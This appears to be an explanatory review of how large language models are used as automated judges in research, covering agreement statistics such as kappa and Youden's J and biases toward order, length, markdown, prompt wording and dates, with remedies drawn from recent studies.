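# Language models as judges of text in research: their errors, their bias toward machine-written text, and how to validate them

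## How language models serve as judges, and how their accuracy is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. LLMs, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, which lets them respond to written instructions. In a typical study, a researcher wants to evaluate several hundred outputs from a system, such as a chatbot or a new method for summarising news. Grading them by hand could take weeks, so the researcher sends each output to an LLM with grading instructions (the prompt) and reports the average grade.

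The use of LLM judges spread within about three years. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human raters, and only 16% of that year's papers compared the two on the same material. The survey itself used language models to read the papers and extract the data. On 110 papers that people also read, the models' combined answer to whether a paper used an LLM judge matched the human answer 95% of the time.

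### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The prompt normally contains the task description, the grading criteria and the text to grade. For a summary, it also includes the source article. For an exam question, it may include a reference answer, which is a solution the researcher trusts. The model's verdict is a number, a label such as "correct" or "unsafe", or a choice among several texts. The model often gives a reason as well, and sometimes suggests improvements to the text. The reason can make the verdict easier to inspect, but it may not describe how the model reached it.

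In pointwise judging, the model scores one text by itself. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the model picks the better one, usually with the option of calling a tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds listwise judging, where the prompt contains three or more texts.

One reason to prefer pointwise judging is that it requires fewer judgments. Comparing every pair among 6 systems takes 15 comparisons per question, while grading each system's answer separately takes 6 gradings. With 21 systems, the numbers are 210 and 21. But in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers. They also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

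Judges also differ in how they are built. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, distinguishes prompted judges (general-purpose models given grading instructions), fine-tuned judges (models with extra training for grading) and multi-agent judges (several models combined). One of its prompted judges answers the question itself before analysing the two responses.

### From word overlap to G-Eval and MT-Bench

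For two decades, BLEU and ROUGE were the standard automatic measures of generated text. They count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. They are fast and free, but they give a low score to "the company dismissed its director" when the reference reads "the firm sacked its boss", and an open-ended request such as a travel blog post has no single reference. Human raters can handle both cases, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers turned to language models as judges to get something like a human rating at the speed of a word count. Yang and colleagues still found automatic metrics in about 95% of papers, with BLEU and ROUGE prominent among the metrics used.

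Later judges followed two methods from 2023. The first, *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as pointwise judges. A prompt states the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model writes a list of evaluation steps. A second prompt combines the instructions, these steps, the article and the summary to be scored, and the model fills in a score.

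Liu and colleagues noticed that models return whole numbers and often settle on the same one, which produces many ties. They therefore weighted each possible score by the probability that the model assigned to it:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

G-Eval calculates a text's score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives probability 0.3 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 5, the result is 3.8. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so G-Eval sampled its answer 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

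G-Eval tested its method on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated on four criteria. It measured agreement with the human ratings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the texts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. With GPT-4, the method averaged 0.514, compared with 0.474 for UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, and 0.165 to 0.205 for three versions of ROUGE. Most of the method's strength seems to have come from the underlying model. The correlation was still 0.500 without the evaluation steps the model wrote for itself, but it fell to 0.401 with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4.

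MT-Bench, the other method, relied mainly on pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result led to the widely repeated claim that a strong judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other.

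Both figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 twice on each pair, with the answers in both orders, and counted the result as a tie if the verdict changed. Excluding ties therefore also excluded these inconsistent verdicts, and it cut the number of votes in the comparison of GPT-4 with humans by over a third, from 1,343 to 859. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. GPT-4 still matched human judgments as well as a second person would have, but people often disagreed with each other on this task.

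### Reliability, validity and four assumptions

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both concepts from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

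Researchers can measure a judge's test-retest reliability without human labels by running it several times on the same items. This measure is useful but easy to overrate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge would get a perfect test-retest score if it always picked whichever answer came first.

Some other label-free statistics reflect the material being judged as well as the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistently the items of a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and so knew which items each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged the answers against their checklists.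 On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the error-free key. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 reported as the judge's reliability would therefore mostly describe the test material.

Validity is harder to establish, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the field has largely assumed it. They reviewed commonly cited papers on language models as judges and found four underlying assumptions: that a judge can stand in for human judgment, that language models are capable evaluators, that judging can be done at scale, and that it is cheap. Their position paper rests on a qualitative review that they acknowledge is incomplete, so it shows that the assumptions are common but does not measure how common.

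Chehbouni and colleagues argue against the assumption that a judge can stand in for human raters, starting with the human labels. Most studies validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores, which is weak evidence if the human scores are themselves muddled. SummEval defined fluency for its raters as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. They compared three later papers that tested judges on SummEval's ratings. One used SummEval's definition but called the opposite of fluency "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The rating scales also differed, and the original raters saw five summaries side by side, while the judges did not. Because of these differences, the correlations may not measure agreement about fluency at all.

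On capability, they cite evidence that models replace the prompt's definition of a criterion with their own, confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and respond to irrelevant features of a text. They also argue that a model's weakness at a task is a reason to doubt its judgments of that task. This last objection is weaker for newer models, at least where answers are objectively right or wrong. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) agreed with the correct label on 67% of JudgeBench pairs, ties excluded, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) agreed on 96%.

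The objection to scalability is that developers use judges to produce training data, to steer training and to grade the finished model, so a system can earn higher scores from judges without improving at the task. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that a judge is usually cheaper than a person. The price difference is large: at the list price of one dollar per million input tokens (word fragments) that Norman and colleagues give for Claude Haiku 4.5, reading 1,000 answers with prompts of 1,500 tokens each costs $1.50. But Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this price leaves out energy use, lost work for human annotators and the damage from wrong results.

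### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

For any given material, researchers can test the assumption that a language model can replace a person as judge. In an invented example, a person and a model each accept or reject the same 100 answers, and the person's verdict, called the human label, serves as the standard.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 80 | 5 | 85 |
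| Human rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Here both accept 80 of the 100 answers and both reject 5, so raw agreement is 85%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would also score 85%, because it would match the human on the 85 answers the human accepted.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two raters would reach by luck. The human accepts 85% of answers and the judge 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the time and both would reject 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 78%. Then

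kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything gets exactly 0.

Unlike kappa, sensitivity and specificity show which way a judge errs. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, here 80 of 85, or 0.94. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, here 5 of 15, or 0.33. Despite 85% agreement, this judge accepts 10 of the 15 bad answers, so it fails if its purpose is to catch them.

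Youden's J combines the two rates: sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.27 in the example. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it, or the equivalent balanced accuracy (the plain average of sensitivity and specificity), for choosing a judge. Their main reason is that agreement and kappa both depend on the mix of good and bad answers in the test set. Keeping the judge from the example exactly as it is and changing only the mix gives:

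| Share of good answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 98% | 93% | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

From the middle row to the last, the same judge's agreement goes up while its kappa goes down. The F1 score, a common measure that ignores correctly rejected answers, is an even worse measure here, because in the 100-answer example it is higher for accepting every answer (0.92) than for the judge (0.91).

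J also has a direct meaning for research. The pass rate that a judge reports for a system is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With the example's judge, a system with 85% good answers gets a reported rate of 90%, and a system with 65% gets 84.5%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 5.5, which is 20 times J. This rule holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems, which is not the case when it favours one system's style.

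Collot and colleagues describe a case with 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher raw accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses were harmless. The first has the higher J (the sum of the two rates minus 1), 0.61 to 0.49. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy, the average of the same two rates, selected the judge that best ranked the systems under test 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw accuracy. The simulation drew error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, a wider range than real judges span, so the size of the advantage in practice is uncertain.

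They reject kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is to measure accuracy against the truth. This argument is persuasive where a truth exists. For matters of taste, where a human label is one opinion among several, consistency between raters may be all we can measure. Pairwise judging also raises the problem less often, because the better answer can appear in either position, so the labels are roughly balanced.

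Researchers also use measures other than Cohen's kappa. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to Scott's pi in *Judging the Judges* because of documented theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled verdicts. On the 100 answers, the two measures hardly differ (0.31 and 0.32). Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters and graded scales. Correlation, which G-Eval used, suits numerical scores but does not detect a constant offset, so a judge that marks every text one point too high still correlates perfectly.

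### What published agreement figures look like

Current work often shows a gap between agreement and kappa. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed on 90.8% of items in the main dataset, with a kappa of 0.45. On a secondary dataset, agreement was lower, at 83.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.49. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83% in the main dataset and 68% in the secondary one. Both measures compare the judges only with each other, and two judges can make the same mistake.

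Thakur and colleagues had thirteen judge models mark answers to trivia questions, a task on which individual people matched the human majority 98.5% of the time. The judge Llama-3 8B agreed with humans on more than 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Even judges with over 90% agreement sometimes gave a system a total score that differed from the human score by more than 10 points.

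Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026, including models released that year. Agreement with humans was between 79% and 85%, excluding ties, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the difference, can explain only part of it. If chance agreement between two options is 50%, an agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The kappas seem to include the ties that the percentages leave out. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, the highest kappa, 0.51, corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%, almost exactly the same as GPT-4's in 2023 with ties counted. The figure has barely changed in three years, although models have improved. This is unsurprising, because the test's human raters agree with each other no more often than that.

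*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a higher median kappa of 0.78 between judges and human experts across ten studies. But an overall kappa can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a majority vote of three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as the best single judge (0.75). Its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

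## The errors judges make: order, length, format, wording and answers they cannot check

To find out what a judge responds to, which an agreement figure does not show, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order or layout of the answers, and ask the judge again. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured twelve biases with automated edits like these. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tested twelve and found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, were still highly susceptible to several. Work cited by Chehbouni and colleagues has shown that people can also manipulate judges.

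The results of such tests come in two forms. A reversal rate is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, in either direction. A net preference is the share of verdicts in favour of a feature minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. The two can differ widely for the same judge. If lengthening an answer changes 18 of 100 verdicts in its favour and 18 against it, the reversal rate is 36% and the net preference for length is 0.

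### Order

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test runs each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counts how often the winner changes. Some of these reversals happen by chance. A judge that picks answer A in 86% of runs, whatever the order, will contradict itself in 24% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Running the judge twice in the same order shows how many reversals to expect from chance. The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish bias from chance, because random reversals favour the first position as often as the second, while position bias favours one of them.

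*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five judges released in 2024 or 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. When given two identical answers, no judge had a net preference of more than 0.04 for either position. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

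That test is easy because a judge can see that the texts are the same and call a tie. Soumik also asked for verdicts in both orders on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Ties rose from 3% to 14% of verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, though some of these conflicts will be due to chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found fewer reversals as models improved, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

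Order affects a judge's choice most when the options are close. *FrontierFinance* (2026) sorted finance questions into easy, medium and hard by having three models compare them in pairs, then repeated 20,000 comparisons with the two questions swapped. The consensus winner changed in 7% of cases overall, but in 28% of the close calls, 11% of the clear ones and 2% of the very clear ones. Papers that report a small improvement over an earlier method depend on such close calls.

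The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record conflicting verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. In Soumik's MT-Bench tests, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks more attractive. Much of that loss occurs because LLMBar has no ties, so every recorded tie counts as an error, even though a verdict from a single order would often have been right. Order swapping therefore suits comparisons where a tie is a legitimate result. When every item has a right answer, a reversal is more useful as a sign that a person should look at the pair.

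Randomising the order across items needs only one call per pair. It stops position bias from favouring one system on average, but it leaves each verdict as uncertain as before.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them is not always a mistake. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a system's win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. A test of length bias therefore has to add words without adding information.

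Soumik tested five judges on two sets of answers. In the first, a model elaborated on 50 answers without adding facts, which lengthened them from 64 words to 178 on average. Llama 3.3-70B and the two Gemini models had a net preference of 0.24 to 0.44 for the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12, which on 50 pairs may well be chance. In the second set, Soumik cut 25 good answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred it in at least 88% of cases, which suggests that they can recognise completeness, although three of them also favoured longer answers that added no facts.

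Two recent findings on length seem to conflict. One 2026 study found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the judge's verdict. But in *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 paper from Microsoft and Yonsei University, changing the length of answers reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of tests, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*.

The two studies measured different things. The first correlated length with verdicts across naturally occurring pairs of answers, which also differ in accuracy, tone and content. A longer answer may win in one pair because it is thorough and lose in another because it rambles. These effects can cancel, leaving a correlation near zero even if length influences many verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* edited the same answer and asked the judge again, so most other differences stayed fixed. Its reversal rate counts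 changes in both directions, so they do not cancel.

Even so, the 36.6% probably overstates GPT-4o's length bias, because a rewrite that shortens an answer can also remove something useful, and some verdicts would have changed on a second run without any edit. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model. The weak correlation is reassuring if two systems write answers of similar average length. If a new method makes outputs systematically longer, the editing experiment is the relevant finding, because length then changes for only one system.

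Remedies for length bias are weak. None of Soumik's strategies reduced it for every judge, and asking for step-by-step analysis moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. *Auditing the Judge* proposes using a regression to estimate how much a feature such as length shifts the verdict, then subtracting that effect without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this method corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

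Human labels may also be an unreliable check on a judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) concludes that either its own definition of quality is incomplete or people's preferences on open-ended answers are largely preferences for length. The paper recommends publishing the judge's agreement with people alongside that of the best predictor deliberately given limited information. If a rule that uses only length agrees with people almost as often as the judge does, the judge's agreement rate is weak evidence that it assesses content.

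### Markdown, lists and tone

Chatbots often write in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. To test whether judges reward it, Soumik gave them the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. The net preference for markdown was larger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama, where the two were about equal.

| Judge | Net preference for padded answers | Net preference for markdown | Markdown chosen in the 30-pair check |
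|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Headings and lists can make a text easier to read, so the judges' preference for them might be justified. Soumik therefore asked people to choose between the two versions of 30 answers. People chose markdown 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

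This very small check rests on two people, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" all 30 times. The stated margin of error for the human figure, 13 points either way, assumes the 60 verdicts are independent, but they concern only 30 texts, so the true margin is probably wider. The 40-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to explain by chance, but the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable. Llama's 17-point gap may understate its preference for markdown because it called about seven ties and chose markdown in 22 of the remaining 23 pairs.

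The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and reasoning, but their net preferences for it in creative writing were 0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o favoured markdown for factual questions (+0.40) and prose for creative writing (−0.45), which helps explain its low overall figure.

*Auditing the Judge* found a much stronger effect of layout on the same model. It examined 1,830 cases in which judges and people disagreed, looked for features that could explain the disagreement, and then rewrote answers to add each feature. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A professional tone reversed 15.4% on average, and technical jargon 8.3%. These figures count reversals in both directions, which again explains part of the contrast with Soumik's near-neutral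 result for GPT-4o. The edits also differ, since rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may change its content as well as its layout.

Soumik recommends removing the markup from all answers before judging. This works when the layout is irrelevant to the research question. If readers will see the layout, it is better to score it as a separate criterion. Asking the judge for step-by-step analysis reduced the net preference somewhat, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Earlier work reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting sways human raters too.

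### Different verdicts from identical runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the effect on 29 questions, each with two answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models, compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict for that question.

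The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. One question reached 56%, which was possible because the judge could call a tie. Verdicts were stable on knowledge questions and least stable on coding, writing and reasoning questions.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most probable word each time, reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's computers, where small rounding differences can change a close choice. Larger models also vary at this setting. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and two runs on the same pair disagreed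 6.4% of the time on average.

On a 100-question benchmark, a flip rate of 13.6% means that about 14 verdicts per run differ from the majority verdict. Yagubyan warns that this could reverse the ranking of systems up to 10 points apart, but the danger is smaller than that suggests because random flips go in both directions and largely cancel. If the flips are independent, a system's win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 3.4 points. The results in *Pinned and Still Unstable* are consistent with this, since the same system won overall in all ten runs even though individual verdicts changed.

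Pointwise scores vary as well. In Yagubyan's data, a single score on the 10-point scale had a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 points. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If a judge gives one answer an 8 and another a 9 in a single run, that is therefore poor evidence that the second is better.

Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise. A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 runs, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. It is therefore more efficient to run every item a few times and add runs only where the verdicts conflict.

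Disagreement between runs is also a useful warning that a verdict may be unreliable. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) took three votes from its judge on each of 100 items and compared the results with one person's verdicts. The judge agreed with the person on 95% of the items where its vote was unanimous, but on only two of the four where it was split. In *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark for financial analysis, GPT-4o gave the same score all five times in 85.5% of cases, and combining the five scores improved its match with human scores by up to 4%.

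Yagubyan's figures probably overstate the noise in typical research. Both judges are small models from one provider, and the answers were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions, which the paper reports as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written all of those answers, so the result may partly reflect self-preference, which a later section covers.

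### The wording of the prompt and the rubric

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the judging prompt and ran both versions 20 times on ten questions with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Verdicts on some of those questions were almost evenly split, so a few changes could have occurred by chance, but the result is still a reason to treat the prompt as part of the judge.

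*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning, shows how much a scoring rule can matter with newer models. Four qualified planners graded 190 checklist verdicts, and a majority agreed on 164 of them. The judge's kappa against that majority was 0.54 with the stricter of two scoring rules and 0.46 with the other. Under the benchmark's final setup, two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, reached 0.43 and 0.34. This does not show that they are weaker judges, because the researchers picked the scoring rule under which their main judge agreed best with the planners on this sample, and a prompt that works well for one model may not suit another.

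In the same benchmark, some checklist items were worded negatively, so that a "pass" meant the plan contained a mistake. Agreement was lower on these items, both among the experts and for the judge, and in their notes the graders attributed this to the reversed meaning. Wording every item so that a pass is favorable to the plan avoids the problem and has no drawback.

Irrelevant information in the prompt can change a verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added a label to each answer that dated it to 1950 or 2025. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and its rival 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, the difference on creative writing was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its written reasons for these verdicts. The simplest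 protection is to keep dates, file names and system names out of the prompt.

The evidence is mixed on whether a rubric, a written list of criteria, makes verdicts more consistent. Soumik's rubric required separate scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before a verdict. On MT-Bench, it changed agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) found a much larger benefit with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Grading both answers against a checklist before giving an overall verdict raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.79 on content generation. On summaries, using a checklist only as guidance raised it from 0.61 to 0.68.

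The difference may come from the criteria. Soumik applied the same five general headings to every question, and a capable judge probably assesses clarity and accuracy without being told to. A checklist written for the task can list what the text must contain, which the judge might otherwise have to guess.

Asking for analysis before the verdict has worked better, though the effect depends on the model. In Soumik's tests, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 65% on MT-Bench and from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's on either. Combining analysis, a rubric and order swapping gave the best results on MT-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71%, but lowered Llama 3.3-70B's agreement on LLMBar from 67% to 54%.

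### Criteria that run together

Many studies ask for separate scores on qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge may instead base every score on one general impression of the text. A fluent summary of the wrong part of an article would then score well on relevance too, and scores on four criteria would contain little more information than a score on one. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges confuse criteria in this way.

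The direct test is to damage one quality of a text and leave the others intact. If someone introduces grammatical errors into a summary without changing its content, its fluency score should drop and its relevance score should stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* recommends testing with edits to the quality in question, which should change the score, and with edits to the surface only, which should not. People need to check the edits, because one meant to be harmless may alter the meaning.

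Average scores can hint that a judge is not fully separating two criteria. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, with scores from 0 to 2. People gave an average of 1.63 for groundedness (whether the answer follows from the retrieved documents) and 1.24 for correctness. The judge gave 1.67 and 1.44, a smaller gap. Its kappa with the human scores was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness. The judge may have had the retrieved passages and given credit for correctness to answers that followed them, even when the passages did not answer the question, but the averages alone cannot confirm this.

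Agreement between judges on a criterion can also be low because one judge gives nearly every text a similar score. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked answers about financial obligations almost identically for accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. For clarity, recency and relevance in business briefs, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.29. The paper attributes this to Claude Opus 4.6 giving nearly all the briefs similar scores, which left little to rank. GPT-5.2 gave all 25 briefs the same score for citations. A criterion scored this way cannot distinguish between systems, even if every score is fair.

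Scoring one criterion per prompt, as G-Eval did, prevents the judge from copying its first score into the other fields. It requires more calls and does not help if the judge misapplies the criterion.

### Answers the judge could not have produced

To recognise a wrong answer, a judge usually has to know the right one or have a way to check. Suppose it grades an accounting problem that it cannot solve. If it attempts the problem and gets a wrong result, it will reject correct answers and accept those that make the same mistake. If it does not attempt the problem, it can only go by signs such as fluency, confidence and familiar terminology, which wrong answers often share. Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are easier to check than to find, but this is rarely true of questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

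*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 difficult questions written by finance professionals. The professionals also graded 1,200 answers from various models to these questions and to a hard subset of MT-Bench, choosing from "correct", "incorrect" and "Not sure". Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. High average agreement can therefore hide poor performance on the hardest questions, which are often the ones a study is about.

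Giving the judges an expert's answer largely removed the problem. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than solving the question. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about statistics from a body of research on perovskite solar cells, for which the researchers could calculate the right answers. Without a reference, Claude Opus wrongly rejected 30.7% of correct answers and reached a kappa of 0.56. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, reached 0.67 with the reference. A more capable judge would not necessarily solve this problem, because it would still lack the information in the data.

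A reference answer can help judges even on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave eleven openly available judges one good example answer for each question. Agreement between the judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Using five references instead of one raised their average accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%. The extra references came from leading models, so this approach does not need an expert for every question. But judges can also agree more because they all follow the same reference, including its errors.

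Judges can still make errors when they are given a reference answer. A judge may penalise a correct answer for differing from the reference, and if the reference is wrong, the judge will usually be wrong too. A reference that contains only the final result does not help the judge check the reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists as a separate bias the tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the result is right.

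### Judges that are too strict

Researchers often describe LLM judges as lenient, and some are. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes an "agreeableness" bias in 14 models that judged feedback on faulty student programs. GPT-5.4 also gave generous correctness scores in *Unjamming Deferrals*. In other settings, judges mostly err by rejecting good answers.

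*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human verdicts. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, giving it a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. It tended to reject accurate answers that could have been more specific, while people accepted them. With these error rates, the judge would mark 62% of the answers correct where people marked 72% correct.

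Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the same kind of error in programming. They paired each of more than 700 tasks with one correct and one faulty program, and asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, whether the code met the requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix.

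The order of the steps may explain why this result differs from Soumik's finding that analysis improves verdicts. Soumik's prompt required the analysis first, while Jin and Chen's prompts asked for "yes" or "no" first and an explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. Their longest prompt also asked for corrected code if the answer was "no", which may suggest that the code is wrong. Anyone who wants reasons from a judge should therefore ask for them before the verdict, in wording that does not presuppose a fault.

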